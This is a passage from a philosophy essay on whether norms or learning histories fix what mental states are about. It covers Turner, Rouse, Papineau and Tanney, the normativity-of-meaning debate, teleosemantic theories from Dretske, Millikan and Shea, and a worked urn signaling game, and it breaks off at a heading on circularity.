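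Suppose a laboratory technician reports a reading from an instrument she hasn't calibrated. A colleague objects, and someone else says he is being fussy because the error would be tiny. The three have done different things, perhaps from different habits. On Rouse's view they are still taking part in one practice, because each can be right or wrong in responding to the others. He draws on Brandom's idea that the proper response to one action may be another action that itself has a proper response, and that this chain need never end in a regularity that an observer could identify without judging what was proper.

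Rouse thinks it is a mistake to separate norms from the natural world, as though they belonged to another realm that somehow acts on it. According to the review *How Scientific Practices Matter* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks we can't work out what we must answer to apart from "the practical process of holding ourselves accountable to it". The people in the laboratory discover how accurate a reading has to be partly by arguing about particular readings.

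Turner accepts that accounts of this type appear to escape his argument about copying. In *Explaining Normativity* (2007), he objects that Rouse's account escapes by being uninformative and leaves us wondering whether there was anything to explain. In his later reply to other critics, Turner picks out the phrase "mutual accountability" from Rouse's *Practice Theory* (2007). He thinks such phrases add a norm to facts that could be described adequately without one. In the technician's case, the description would be that she tends to skip calibration, her colleague tends to object when people do, she feels embarrassed, and the third person's remark makes her feel better.

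Rouse could say that this leaves out whether the colleague was in fact being fussy. They were arguing about how large an error matters, and a measurement would show only how large the error was. Turner can describe the argument, and might even predict how it will end, without taking a side, but the technician has to take one to decide what to do about the instrument. So Rouse and Turner may be answering different questions, and Turner comes close to admitting this. He reports the theorist Theodore Schatzki's view that the rival accounts of practice conflict only about what needs explaining, and adds that the choice between them is in one sense a matter of taste.

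Many of the questions in the collection *Normativity and Naturalism in the Social Sciences* (2015) come from this long-running dispute. In *Normativity, Practices, and the Substrate* (2021), Turner was still defending a pragmatic account of norms, now with support from developmental psychology. He also drew on the jurist Georg Jellinek's idea that people come to treat what regularly happens as what ought to happen. Rouse's side has suffered from a lack of examples, and the Metapsychology reviewer complained that Rouse "says remarkably little" about which parts of human life he has in mind.

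### Is accountability an empirical notion?

Turner says that if normativists refuse to count feedback as real accountability, they only show that accountability is not an empirical concept. His opponents would agree. Sellars held that to call a state knowledge is not to describe it empirically. So Turner is only restating the disagreement unless he adds the premise that we have no reason to believe in a kind of accountability that explains nothing.

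In *The Argument of Explaining the Normative*, Turner says that social scientists have already explained the facts for which philosophers invoke "normativity". In *Practice Relativism* (2007), he likewise argues that we can explain practices without having to call them normative or conceptual. Suppose an anthropologist wants to know why the people of an island never touch a certain stone. She can cite what they believe about it, how they were brought up and what happens to offenders, without adding that touching the stone really is forbidden. Turner calls taboo a "Good Bad Theory", a fiction that organises people's lives effectively, and he thinks that much talk of obligations is like it.

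But a statement can be true without explaining anyone's behaviour. Turner is sympathetic to the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that explicit normative statements are factual but have no psychological force. If it can be a fact that slavery is wrong, even though its wrongness never caused anyone to oppose it, then it can also be a fact that a witness owes the court a reason. Turner's test therefore doesn't eliminate answerability for reasons. It works better against tacit norms understood as hidden causes of what people do. He says he wants to eliminate a "shadow world of oughts and meanings" behind actual behaviour, and a normativist who never thought of norms as hidden causes can accept that.

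Turner concedes a lot to Gascoigne and Thornton on whether habits have correctness conditions. In the same reply he says that it is odd to call tacit "beliefs" true, or even to call them beliefs, because we attribute them to people to fill gaps in their reasoning and can't tell whether anything of the kind was there beforehand. If he is right, a habit can work or fail but can't be true or false. Gascoigne and Thornton would still deny that such a habit is knowledge, but they and Turner would agree that it doesn't have the kind of content a belief has.

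Turner would like to do without truth and falsity in explanation more generally. One of his critics, José Antonio Noguera, had pointed out that social scientists often explain people's actions by saying they believed something false. Turner answers that we need only say these people would have preferred another belief if they had had more information. He says "pragmatic correctness is enough" for feedback too.

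A naturalist would do better to keep truth, provided that it isn't a norm. A villager who learns that his well is poisoned will stop drinking from it, and so will a villager who believes a false rumour that his well is poisoned. Both change their minds because of what they were told, but only the first had been mistaken about his well. To distinguish them this way, we have to say that what the first villager was told was true.

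### Truth as a descriptive property

Papineau argues in *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), a symposium with Julia Tanney, that truth is not a norm. On his view, truth is like speed. A car travels at a certain speed whether or not anyone cares about speed. If you want it to go fast, you ought to tune the engine, but this "ought" comes from what you want and how engines work. Similarly, a judgement is true or false as a matter of fact, and if you have a reason to want the truth, you ought to judge in ways that tend to produce true judgements. The reason may be personal, as when a driver wants to know which road is open, or moral, as when a doctor owes it to a patient to get the diagnosis right. Papineau holds that no further "ought" belongs to judgement as such.

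He needs a theory that explains, without mentioning norms, how a belief gets its truth conditions. He mentions several and favours teleosemantics, which derives content from what a state or its mechanism was selected or learned for. But he doesn't defend a theory of content in the symposium. He mainly claims that if some theory of this kind works, norms of judgement are no special problem for naturalists. He adds that theories which build norms into content face three difficulties that his own view avoids.

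Papineau describes an elderly man who believes he is unlikely to develop cancer and, realising that the true figure might upset him, arranges never to come across it. Papineau also imagines a youth who hears that people with an inflated opinion of themselves do better in life, and who goes looking for flattering evidence. Neither is doing what he would need to do to have true beliefs on the subject, but neither wants them, and Papineau can't see any other sense in which they are acting wrongly. He thinks the old man has no reason to seek the truth, whereas a normativist might say that there is always some reason to seek it, and that the man's peace of mind outweighs it. True beliefs do help people to get what they want, but only where the beliefs affect what they do, and the man may be unable to do anything about cancer.

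Papineau admits that a determined opponent can insist that the man has broken a special norm of judgement. I think the opponent has a better reply, or at least one that a normativist should prefer.

The man is avoiding further evidence, not believing something against the evidence he has. A norm that required people to fit their beliefs to the evidence they have wouldn't require anyone to see a doctor. A proper test would need someone who has read his results and still believes the opposite because it is more pleasant. Papineau says in a note that he doubts people can do this. His examples therefore show only that nobody has to go looking for the truth, which is a weaker conclusion than he wanted.

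Papineau's argument is stronger when he asks where special norms of judgement would get their force. People's dispositions can't explain why we ought to judge that 1,000 plus 2 is 1,002, because individuals and whole communities make mistakes. McDowell and others end up treating the norm as basic. Papineau understands why he should do what is morally required, and why he should do what will get him what he wants, but he doesn't see why he should follow a norm that is neither moral nor a means to what he wants. On his view, you ought to judge that the answer is 1,002 because that is a way of judging truly, and you have some reason to want to judge truly. Normativists can't easily deny that such reasons exist. Once beliefs have content, people will have ordinary moral and personal reasons to get them right, and the special norms will require nothing more.

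This makes the special norms look unnecessary. But Papineau goes too far when he says that problems about rule-following arise only for theories that explain content by norms. Kripke's sceptic asks why 1,002 is the true answer to the question the person has in mind. Saying that she ought to judge truly doesn't help until something has settled what would be true, and Papineau leaves that to the theory of content.

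Animals, infants and careless adults remain a difficulty for the normativist. A dog that digs where it saw someone bury a bone seems to believe that the bone is there, but it is hard to see how a dog could observe norms of judgement. If having beliefs requires sensitivity to such norms, then either the dog is sensitive to them or it has no beliefs. McDowell says that dumb animals are "natural beings and no more". Papineau agrees that an animal's beliefs differ greatly from an adult's, but he sees no reason to turn the differences into a division between real thought and mechanical response. Adults are a problem too, because psychologists have found that they regularly violate principles of logic and elementary probability. Papineau thinks that people mostly form beliefs by quick and dirty methods, but can set themselves to use reliable ones when something important, such as getting a man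 to the moon, depends on the result. Norms of judgement come in at this point, among creatures that already have beliefs and can think about whether those beliefs are true.

A naturalist who hasn't yet chosen a theory of content should find this the most persuasive of his arguments.

Someone in that position can see that the dog is looking for the bone without first deciding what norms are. But even if the dog has beliefs, it doesn't follow that a trained movement has content. The dog could act on its belief by digging, guarding the spot, or growling at another dog that comes near, while a habit may produce only one kind of response.

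Millikan describes her version of teleosemantics in terms of biological norms, in the sense that a heart is supposed to pump. Papineau also supports teleosemantics, but he explains content without norms. He takes a norm to imply something about what ought to be done, and he thinks that facts about natural selection imply nothing of the kind. Even if evolution designed his knuckles for hitting people, it doesn't follow that he ought to hit anyone, and he calls that inference a "vulgar, and indeed dangerous, error". He also believes that evolution designed our beliefs to track the facts, but he denies that this shows that they ought to. The disagreement matters less for habits than it might seem, because if a history of selection or learning can give a state something to be wrong about, then the state can be wrong whether or not we call its function a norm.

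### Tanney's reply

Tanney argues, against Papineau, that truth is already the standard for belief before anyone wants it. People don't choose what to believe, so "beliefs aim at the truth" can't be an instruction for those who happen to want the truth. Suppose a woman gives up her astrologer because she wants true beliefs. That desire explains her decision only if she also believes that horoscopes are unreliable, and when we cite that belief, we assume she holds it to be true. A second desire for truth couldn't explain why she holds it to be true, because that desire would have to work through another belief.

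Papineau can accept much of this. He doesn't say that people form beliefs out of a desire for truth, and he thinks most of the time they don't worry about truth at all. He uses the desire only to explain why someone ought to judge in a certain way. He can also agree that beliefs aim at truth by their nature, since he thinks their function is to track the facts. He and Tanney would still disagree about whether such an aim is a norm.

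Her argument about mistakes is harder to answer. A baseball fielder who drops an easy catch has committed an error, but he is still playing baseball. Likewise, someone who believes a falsehood still has a belief, and someone who misuses a word may still have said something. Tanney calls these "internal" errors and argues that accounts based on natural laws have trouble allowing for them. If a state counts as a belief about green things only when green things cause it, then a blue thing seen in bad light produces some other state, not a false belief about green things. She objects similarly to normativists who turn norms into strict conditions for thought. If nothing counts as an action unless it is rational, there can't be irrational actions. She therefore expects no theory of content to succeed, whether it uses norms or not.

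This is too pessimistic about theories that appeal to functions. A heart with a leaking valve is still a heart, although it fails to do what hearts are for. A naturalist who defines beliefs by their function can hope to allow for false beliefs in the same way, but she would have to show that beliefs have functions specific enough to distinguish a false belief about green things from a true one about blue things in bad light.

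Tanney disagrees with McDowell about animals. She thinks it makes sense to attribute beliefs to dogs and small children because doing so helps us understand what they do. They can't explain or justify themselves, and she says they may be responsive to the norms of rationality without being responsible to them. A dog could then be mistaken about a bone although nobody can hold the mistake against it, which gives a normativist a reason to separate correctness from answerability.

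### Does "correct" imply "ought"?

Many normativists would say that a naturalist who calls a dog's belief incorrect has already let a norm in, because what is incorrect is not as it ought to be. Philosophers have worked out this argument most fully for words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the classic version to a paper that Paul Boghossian published in 1989:

1. If "green" means green, then it is correct to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green.
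2. So if "green" means green, a speaker ought to apply the word to a thing if and only if the thing is green.

Nobody disputes the premise. The conclusion can't be right as it stands, because there are far too many green things for anyone to call them all green. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi point out that it is too weak to say instead that a speaker ought to apply the word only if the thing is green. This implies that she has no obligation to call a red fire engine green, but not that she has an obligation to avoid doing so. Daniel Whiting suggests replacing "ought" with "may", so that a speaker may call a thing green if and only if it is green. This avoids both problems, since nobody has to do everything she may do.

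Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object to the inference from meaning to obligation. Like other critics of Kripke, they argue that "correct" may only sort uses of a word into true and false ones, and they note that dictionaries list both normative and non-normative uses of "correct". A normativist can reply that "correct" is normative here, but she then needs to argue for that claim and can no longer infer obligation from meaning alone.

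Hattiangadi asks what sort of obligation it could be. A real obligation doesn't disappear because someone would rather not fulfil it. Two friends might pass a train journey by calling everything the wrong colour, with neither caring about speaking the truth or expecting to hear it. If one says that the other's hair is green, she says something false, but on Hattiangadi's view she hasn't failed in any obligation. Whiting would say that she has, though not a serious one. Claudine Verheggen is not persuaded. She observes that such a speaker says what she does precisely because of what the words mean, so their meaning gives nobody a reason to criticise her. It is hard to disagree, since the game depends on "green" meaning green.

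Some normativists reply that correctness is more than truth, borrowing a distinction from Gideon Rosen. A pianist who plays the *Moonlight Sonata* correctly plays certain notes in a certain order. To call the performance correct is to say that it has whatever feature makes performances of that piece correct, which is more than listing the notes. Likewise, to call a use of "green" correct may be to say more than that it is true, and the extra part may be normative. Glüer and Wikforss answer that the extra part could just as well be non-normative. They add that the normative and non-normative notions of correctness sort uses of "green" in the same way, so a normativist has to explain why the theory of meaning needs the normative one.

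Boghossian no longer thinks that correctness brings an "ought" with it. As he points out in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, someone who means addition by "+" and wants to mislead her audience ought to give an incorrect answer. He still calls correctness normative, because it involves evaluation by a standard. A false belief is defective, he says, even if the believer had misleading evidence and ought to have believed what she did. But he doesn't think this is much of a problem for naturalists. To allow for ordinary mistakes, any theory that bases meaning on dispositions has to appeal to what people would say in ideal conditions, and the difference between their ideal and actual responses might be all the normativity there is.

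Boghossian worries more about justification. When someone calls a leaf green, her understanding of the word seems to give her a reason to use it, and a mere disposition to say "green" wouldn't give her one. He suggests, though he admits this is only a hint, that understanding provides an intuition that the word fits. The problem of how a speaker justifies her use of a word could remain unsolved even if we knew exactly what made the use correct.

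Normativists can also look for the "ought" in belief rather than in words. In an argument Boghossian discusses, Allan Gibbard observes that nobody ought to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white, and he takes this to follow from the meaning of "nothing". Boghossian accepts the "ought" but thinks it comes from the nature of belief, since hopes and desires can have the same contents but have different norms, if they have any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Glüer and Wikforss doubt that belief has such a norm either. To follow the rule that I should believe only what is true, I must first find out what is true, such as whether it is raining. By then I already have a belief about the rain, so the rule can't guide me in forming it.

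More recent writers, including Maguire and Woods (2020) and Bergamaschi Ganapini (2021), have added to these doubts by emphasising that practical and moral considerations may also bear on what someone should believe. If they do, a belief can be correct, in the sense of true, while it remains open whether the person just plain ought to have it. Papineau's elderly man would be an example. On the other side, Hlobil (2015) and Tracy (2020) have argued that a norm can apply to a thinker who neither follows nor accepts it, as a law can to a citizen. This would answer the objection about guidance. But a normativist who accepts this argument has less reason to deny content to dogs and habits, because a creature would no longer have to recognise a norm to be subject to it.

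In the December 2022 revision of their encyclopedia entry, Glüer and Wikforss reported little consensus on whether meaning or content is normative, and judged that the normativist case against naturalism had not yet been fully made. They are hardly neutral, but Boghossian, who does think correctness is normative, also thinks naturalism can survive this.

The critics seem to be right about "ought", because to call something correct is to say that it meets a standard, which leaves open whether anyone ought to do anything about it. So a naturalist can say that a fielder's arm had the weight of the ball wrong without implying that the arm had an obligation. But she still has to explain why the ball's weight is the standard, because removing "ought" does not solve Kripke's problem about error.

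## How a history of learning could give a state something to be wrong about

After a winter's practice, the force of a fielder's throw depends on how heavy the balls were, how cold the gymnasium was and how far away the target was. An expert could perhaps work out any of these by studying the fielder's arm, as a forester works out a tree's age from its rings. But a tree with a missing ring isn't mistaken about its age, and it isn't obvious why the arm would be mistaken about the ball.

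Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, explain why correlation isn't enough. Suppose a woman puts on prism glasses that flip the image, and reaches to the left for a cup that is on her right. We would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But the activity in her visual system depends on the cup's position as closely as it does in anyone else's, so a theory based only on this dependence couldn't count her as wrong. It also couldn't determine what her visual states are about. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one, and their activity correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture.

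Teleosemantics holds that what a state is about depends partly on its history. Of the many things a state correlates with, it is about the one that explains why the state came to guide behaviour as it does. Defenders of the view disagree about which kind of history matters and whether learning is enough by itself.

### What reward recruits

Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, set out his version in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, a critical commentary on the book, illustrates it with a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a bar can release food. The bar works only while a light is on. The rat already has some internal perceptual state, C, that occurs when the light is on. Dretske's account then goes like this:

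1. C indicates that the light is on. Dretske means this strictly, so that C would not have occurred if the light had been off.
2. At first C has no connection with the bar. The rat presses the bar by chance, and gets food if the light is on.
3. The food strengthens the link between C and pressing, until C causes the rat to press. C gets this role because it indicates the light. If C had come and gone at random, food would not have followed it reliably enough to build the link.
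4. C now has the function of indicating that the light is on, and a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

An engineer does something similar when she puts a metal strip in a thermostat because the strip bends with the temperature. On Dretske's view, the strip then represents the temperature, but its function comes from her intentions. The rat's state gets its function from reward instead, so that function doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

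Error becomes possible at the fourth step, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. If a blow on the head sets off C in the dark, C fails to do what training recruited it to do, which is to indicate that the light is on. The rat then presses the bar because it wrongly represents the light as on.

The trouble lies in the first step. Suppose a camera flash can also set off C. It could presumably have done so during training, even if nobody brought a camera. Then C never depended strictly on the light. It indicated that either the light was on or a flash had gone off. This is still true when a flash sets off C after training, so C is not in error. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also concludes that Dretske failed to build representation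 out of correlation and function, but thinks that parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

An obvious repair is to relax the first step. A reward can strengthen a link with a state that only makes the light more likely, as long as food follows often enough.

### Millikan's hoverflies

In Ruth Millikan's theory, a mechanism's purpose depends on the occasions that explain why the mechanism still exists. Those occasions can be rare, so the mechanism doesn't have to achieve its purpose reliably. She points out that very few sperm reach an ovum, but reaching one is still what their tails are for, because only the sperm that got there left descendants.

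A signal gets its meaning from the occasions on which its users succeeded. A honeybee that has found nectar dances at an angle to the vertical, and other bees fly off at the same angle to the sun. When such flights succeeded in the past, it was because there was nectar in that direction. So the dance means that there is nectar there, and it is false if there isn't, however carefully the bee danced. Past successes can also give meaning to a new dance. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, credits Millikan with observing that a dance at exactly 42.5 degrees would have its meaning even if no bee had ever danced at that angle.

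Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, uses another insect to answer Kripke, who had argued that neither past behaviour nor present dispositions determine which rule someone is following. A male hoverfly hovers in one spot until something flies past, then turns and accelerates to intercept it. Females are all about the same size and fly at about eight metres a second, so a simple rule is enough. The male takes the angle of the target's image on his retina, subtracts a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, and turns by the result plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, he has to turn 130 degrees.

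Suppose that no female's image ever crossed a male's retina in a certain direction at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Then a second rule, which Millikan calls the "quoverfly" rule, fits every successful chase in history just as well. Under this rule, the male does the same as before at all other speeds but stays put in that range. If all hoverflies also have a blind spot there, the quoverfly rule fits their dispositions too. Millikan still denies that they have the purpose of following it. Males who caught females did so because they made the right turns, and the clause about staying put contributed nothing. Her analogy is a red coat with a fur lining, which keeps her warm because of the fur and not because it is "fur-lined and red". A male that stays put because of his blind spot is therefore failing to do what his mechanism is for, even if every other male would do the same.

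This is a good answer to the problem about error, because it bases the standard on the explanation of past success, and what a creature is disposed to do can depart from that standard. The answer assumes that the quoverfly rule really is the more complicated one, and doesn't just look that way to people who describe the world as we do. Millikan admits this. She takes there to be an objective difference between natural properties and artificial ones put together from them, and says that defending this piece of common sense isn't her job. A sceptic could dispute that difference, but would then be doubting explanations in biology and physics as well as claims about meaning.

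Hoverflies inherit their rule, whereas fielders and people doing sums learn theirs. Millikan extends the theory to learning through the example of a rat that eats soap and soon falls ill. Rats have an inborn mechanism that makes them avoid the taste of whatever they ate before an illness, and this mechanism survived because it kept their ancestors from eating poison. After its illness, this rat acquires the purpose of not eating what tastes like soap, even if no rat ever ate soap before. It has this purpose even if soap is harmless and the illness came from an infection.

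A circus poodle riding a bicycle likewise has a purpose that none of its ancestors had, because it is using the skills by which dogs have always learned to get their dinner. Millikan thinks that people come to mean addition by "plus" in the same general way, through the effect of arithmetic training on whatever mechanisms humans have for forming concepts. She leaves psychologists to identify these mechanisms. Until they do, her reply to Kripke is more convincing about hoverflies than about addition, because we know roughly why turning correctly helped hoverflies but don't yet know why the mechanism that lets us learn to add helped our ancestors.

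### Feedback as a source of functions

Shea relaxes Dretske's requirement that an indicator never occur without what it indicates. For Shea, a state carries information about a condition if the condition is more or less probable given the state than it is otherwise. For the rat's state C, this means that P(light on | C) is greater than P(light on). This difference in probability must hold for the same reason across the range of cases in question. A flash could occasionally trigger C, even during training, without destroying the correlation.

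Information of this kind is everywhere, so Shea needs a way of choosing among the correlations. He starts with the system's functions. An outcome is a function of the system if the system can reach it in varying circumstances and if some process has stabilised the behaviour because it led to that outcome. He recognises three such processes: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to the survival of the organism. Deliberate design can also give a system functions, but these depend on the designer's own mental states. In one experiment he discusses, people reached quickly for a screen, gaining 100 points for touching a green circle and losing 100 for touching a red one that overlapped it. They learned to touch mainly the part of the green circle outside the red one. Hitting that part became a function of their reaching because the points stabilised it, and we can say this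 without knowing why people care about points.

Shea thinks that feedback can create a function directly, whereas Millikan thinks that a learned purpose derives its authority from the evolution of the learning mechanism. On his view, a rat that learns to press a lever that stimulates its brain's reward centres acquires a new function, even though pressing the lever does nothing for the rat's survival or its offspring.

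What a state represents then depends on how the system reaches the outcome. Shea imagines a machine that runs along a track. One register, r, varies with the machine's position, and another, t, determines where it will stop. The machine uses the difference between them to drive its wheels. At first t changes at random, but if the machine happens to stop at a power source and recharge, t keeps its current value. From then on the machine returns to the power source from anywhere on the track. Register t represents the location of the power source, because its correlation with that location explains how the machine gets back there. If electrical noise disturbs r and the machine stops too soon, we can explain the failure by saying that r misrepresented the machine's position.

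The fielder's arm is a little like register t. Suppose a setting in his motor system controls how hard he throws, and over the years it has risen when he used heavier balls and fallen when he used lighter ones. Unlike a key that doesn't fit a lock, the setting has a history of adjustment. It therefore correlates with the weight of the ball, and this correlation helps explain why his throws reach first base. If Shea's theory is right, the setting represents the ball as having a certain weight, and on the first day of spring it is wrong.

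But suppose he had never thrown a ball of any other weight. The weight might then be only a background condition, like gravity. A frog couldn't catch flies with its tongue if gravity were very different, but Shea denies that anything in the frog represents gravity as normal, because causal explanations don't include every condition they rely on. If the ball's weight is only a background condition for the fielder, his spring throws fail without anything in his arm having been wrong. So whether they were mistakes depends on facts about his past, which can be hard to establish.

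Shea gives two reasons for relying on past rather than future correction. First, almost any behaviour would be stabilised in some circumstances, so a forward-looking theory would give a system far too many functions. Second, what will happen later can't explain why the system behaves as it does now. He adds that functions and contents of this kind are descriptive, which puts him on Papineau's side in the dispute about whether functions are norms.

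### A sender, a receiver and four urns

Signaling games are a simple model of how meaning might arise from feedback. David Lewis introduced them to philosophy, and Brian Skyrms studied how players could learn them. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the simplest one. The world is in state A or state B, with equal probability. A sender sees the state and sends signal 1 or signal 2. A receiver sees only the signal and performs act A, which is rewarded in state A, or act B, which is rewarded in state B. Nothing connects either signal with either state in advance. There are two perfect systems, one with signal 1 for A and signal 2 for B, and the other the reverse.

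The players learn by drawing balls from urns. The sender has an urn for each state, and the receiver has an urn for each signal. Each player draws a ball from the urn for the current state or signal, does what it indicates and puts it back. If the act suits the state, each player adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. Suppose that in the first round the state is A, the sender draws signal 1 and the receiver draws act A.

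| Urn | At the start | After one success |
|---|---|---|
| Sender, state A | one ball for signal 1, one for signal 2 | two for signal 1, one for signal 2 |
| Sender, state B | one for signal 1, one for signal 2 | no change |
| Receiver, signal 1 | one for act A, one for act B | two for act A, one for act B |
| Receiver, signal 2 | one for act A, one for act B | no change |

Before this round the players' chance of success was 1/2. In state A they can now succeed by way of signal 1, with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, or by way of signal 2, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Together that makes 11/18. In state B the corresponding figures are 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, which make 5/12. The states are equally likely, so the overall chance is

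1/2 × 11/18 + 1/2 × 5/12 = 37/72,

or about 51.4 per cent. The players have improved slightly overall, although they have become worse at dealing with state B.

Signal 1 has also begun to carry information. The sender sends it with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 when the state is A counted together with the chance of A, and 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for B, so the probability of A given signal 1 is

(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4) = 4/7.

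The signal raises the probability of A from 1/2 to 4/7. The usual measure of this change is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, log2(8/7), which is about 0.19 bits in favour of A. A perfect signal would carry one bit.

The probability of B given signal 2 has also changed. It is now 3/5, which is about 0.26 bits in favour of B. So signal 2 carries more information about B than signal 1 carries about A, although the players have never used it. Signal 2 would therefore be the more meaningful of the two on a theory based on correlation alone, but on a theory based on history it doesn't mean anything yet, because its correlation with B hasn't explained any success. Signal 1 has been used successfully only once. Shea allows that a creature can sometimes learn from a single episode, but he treats stabilisation as a matter of degree.

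Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in *Learning to signal* (2009), cited in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011), that the players in this game approach perfect signalling in the long run with probability one. By symmetry, the two perfect systems are equally likely to emerge. The result doesn't extend to every larger game. With three states, signals and acts, the players can settle into using one signal for two of the states and both other signals for the third. Even in the small game, the theorem concerns only the limit. Each urn keeps the balls it started with, so the sender might still send the wrong signal at any stage.

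Suppose that for thousands of rounds the state has usually been A when the sender sent signal 1. Then in one round the state is B, and the sender draws one of the few balls for signal 1 from its urn for state B. The receiver performs act A, and neither player adds a ball. The receiver's urn for signal 1 is full of balls for act A because of the earlier rounds. So signal 1 means that the state is A, and in this round it is false.

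Being wrong differs from failing here, because a signal can be false even when the act succeeds. After the false signal, the receiver might draw one of the rare balls for act B. That act would suit the state, so both players would add a ball. If the sender instead sends signal 1 in state A and the receiver draws act B, the act fails although the signal is true. This partly answers the suspicion that a product of feedback can only succeed or fail.

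We can set up the game and describe the error without an "ought". "Success" only named the event after which the players add balls. The description did need a "because", since the signal's meaning depends on what explains the contents of the urns, and a critic should attack that point. He might ask why the explanation cites state A and not "state A, or state B on the day of the false signal". Millikan's reply about the red coat applies here, because the extra clause adds nothing to the explanation. A normativist could also object that we can tell the signal was false but the players can't, since they add a ball after two errors that cancel out, just as they do when both get it right. This is true, and it means that the players lack what Haugeland required for thought about objects, but it doesn't show that the signal wasn't false.

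### Fly, food or small dark thing?

A frog will flick out its tongue at a fly, and also at a small dark pellet thrown past it. Certain cells in its eye fire in both cases. The frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if those cells represent a fly or food, but not if they represent a small dark moving thing. Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which of these the cells represent if all the small dark things in the frog's past were flies.

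Learning raises the same problem. Stich asks what state C in the trained rat represents. C might represent that the light is on, that the experimenter has closed a switch, or that pressing the bar will produce a piece of Rat Chow, or just food. C indicates all of these, and he doesn't see how Dretske's notion of function could select one. He also describes a dog, Fido, whose owner Clyde beats him when drunk. Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears Clyde fumbling with the lock. Fido's internal state could be about the sound, the fumbling, the drunkenness, Clyde's mood, or the beating he will get if he stays.

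Shea answers Fodor by pointing out that selection is a causal process. Frogs survived because what they swallowed was nutritious, not because it was small and dark. The correlation between the cells and small dark things can help explain the frog's success, but only if we add that small dark things tended to be flies. The correlation with flies explains it without that extra step, and Shea thinks the correlation that explains success most directly determines the content. This rules out both "small dark thing" and the pattern of light on the retina. It doesn't decide between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and Shea accepts that the content is indeterminate between them, suggesting the word "flyish" for it.

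By the same test, C in Stich's rat represents the fact that pressing will produce food, not the light. The light helped the rat only because the bar worked when the light was on, so C's correlation with the fact that pressing will produce food most directly explains the rat's success. If the experimenter leaves the light on but disconnects the food, the rat is wrong when it presses. This is a reasonable description, even if it isn't the one most people would give first.

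Stich worries that if we don't know exactly what a state represents, we may not know when it is wrong. That is sometimes true, but not always. Whether a frog's state represents flies or food, the frog is wrong when it snaps at a pellet, which is neither. The two readings differ only in unusual cases, such as when something edible that isn't a fly flies past.

Stich has a harder example. Monarch butterflies taste foul, and viceroys, as he tells it, only look like them. A bird that has eaten a monarch avoids both. Where there are no viceroys, the bird's internal state indicates monarchs, and where viceroys are common, it indicates that a butterfly is one or the other. Where viceroys are rare, he says, there is no principled way to decide which of these it indicates, so we can't tell whether a bird that avoids a viceroy is making a mistake. This is a serious problem for Dretske's strict notion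 of indication, but much less of one if content depends on what explains the learning. Birds learned to avoid these butterflies because monarchs tasted foul, not because viceroys did, so avoiding a viceroy is a mistake wherever the bird lives, provided that monarchs are common enough for the habit to form.

Such examples provide only limited evidence. Ward (2026) observes that philosophers have relied on a few familiar cases, such as fly detectors and edge detectors, which are strikingly similar. A theory that explains well how a frog detects flies might poorly explain a skill that a person has refined over years for several purposes at once.

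### Reports and commands

In the urn game, signal 1 becomes associated with both state A and act A. It could be a report that the state is A or a command to perform act A, and the balls in the urns are consistent with either reading. The difference matters because a command can't be false. If signal 1 is a command and the sender sends it in state B, a receiver who performs act A has obeyed, and the most we can say is that the sender gave a bad order.

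One reply is that such a simple signal is both a report and an instruction. Philosophers call signals like this pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the *Doctor Dolittle* books. On this view, signal 1 is still partly a report, and that report is false in state B.

Reports and commands become easier to distinguish when the receiver is more flexible. Suppose signal 1 means that there is water nearby. A thirsty receiver approaches, and one carrying something it has to keep dry turns back. No single act goes with the signal, but both responses succeed because there is water nearby, so the signal is a report. If a sender instead used one signal in many different states, and all they had in common was that the receiver should run, the signal would be closer to a command. A fielder's throwing habit looks more like a command to his muscles than a report about the ball. The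 setting that fixes the force of the throw is more plausibly a report, especially if he also uses it when he catches the ball or tosses it to a team-mate.

### A duplicate with no past

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by accident, an exact physical duplicate of a man. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, count this "Swampman" among the most influential challenges to teleosemantics. If content depends on history, Swampman has no thoughts about anything, even though he would greet the man's friends by name.

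A theory that relies only on evolution implies that Swampman's states never acquire content, however much he learns. Shea agrees that they have none at first, but thinks they start to acquire it as soon as feedback shapes what Swampman does. He imagines two swamp monkeys, one that reaches for any grape it sees and another that reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. When they are first created, he says, neither is getting anything right or wrong, because each does what its body disposes it to do. After a while the first monkey has eaten some grapes, and this helps explain why it still reaches as it does. Its reaches can then be correct or incorrect. The second monkey's reaches haven't achieved anything that could give them a function.

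Most people will feel that the first monkey sees the grape from the start. This may be because they imagine an animal that consciously sees a grape, but Shea's theory covers only unconscious and fairly simple processes, not beliefs or conscious experiences. Shea also doesn't give much weight to intuitions about such cases.

The objection from duplicates is weaker when applied to a single habit. Suppose lightning duplicates the fielder on the first morning of spring, while his arm is still set for heavy balls. Both men throw, and both balls sail over the first baseman's head. On a historical theory, the fielder's arm was wrong about the ball and the duplicate's wasn't, though the two arms were identical. This sounds odd, but nothing in the duplicate's past made his arm count as set for one weight rather than another. A critic can still complain that a distinction that has no effect on how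 either man throws isn't worth drawing. The historical theorist has to answer that content helps explain why the fielder has such an arm, whereas only the lightning explains the duplicate's.

### Does the theory assume what it sets out to explain?

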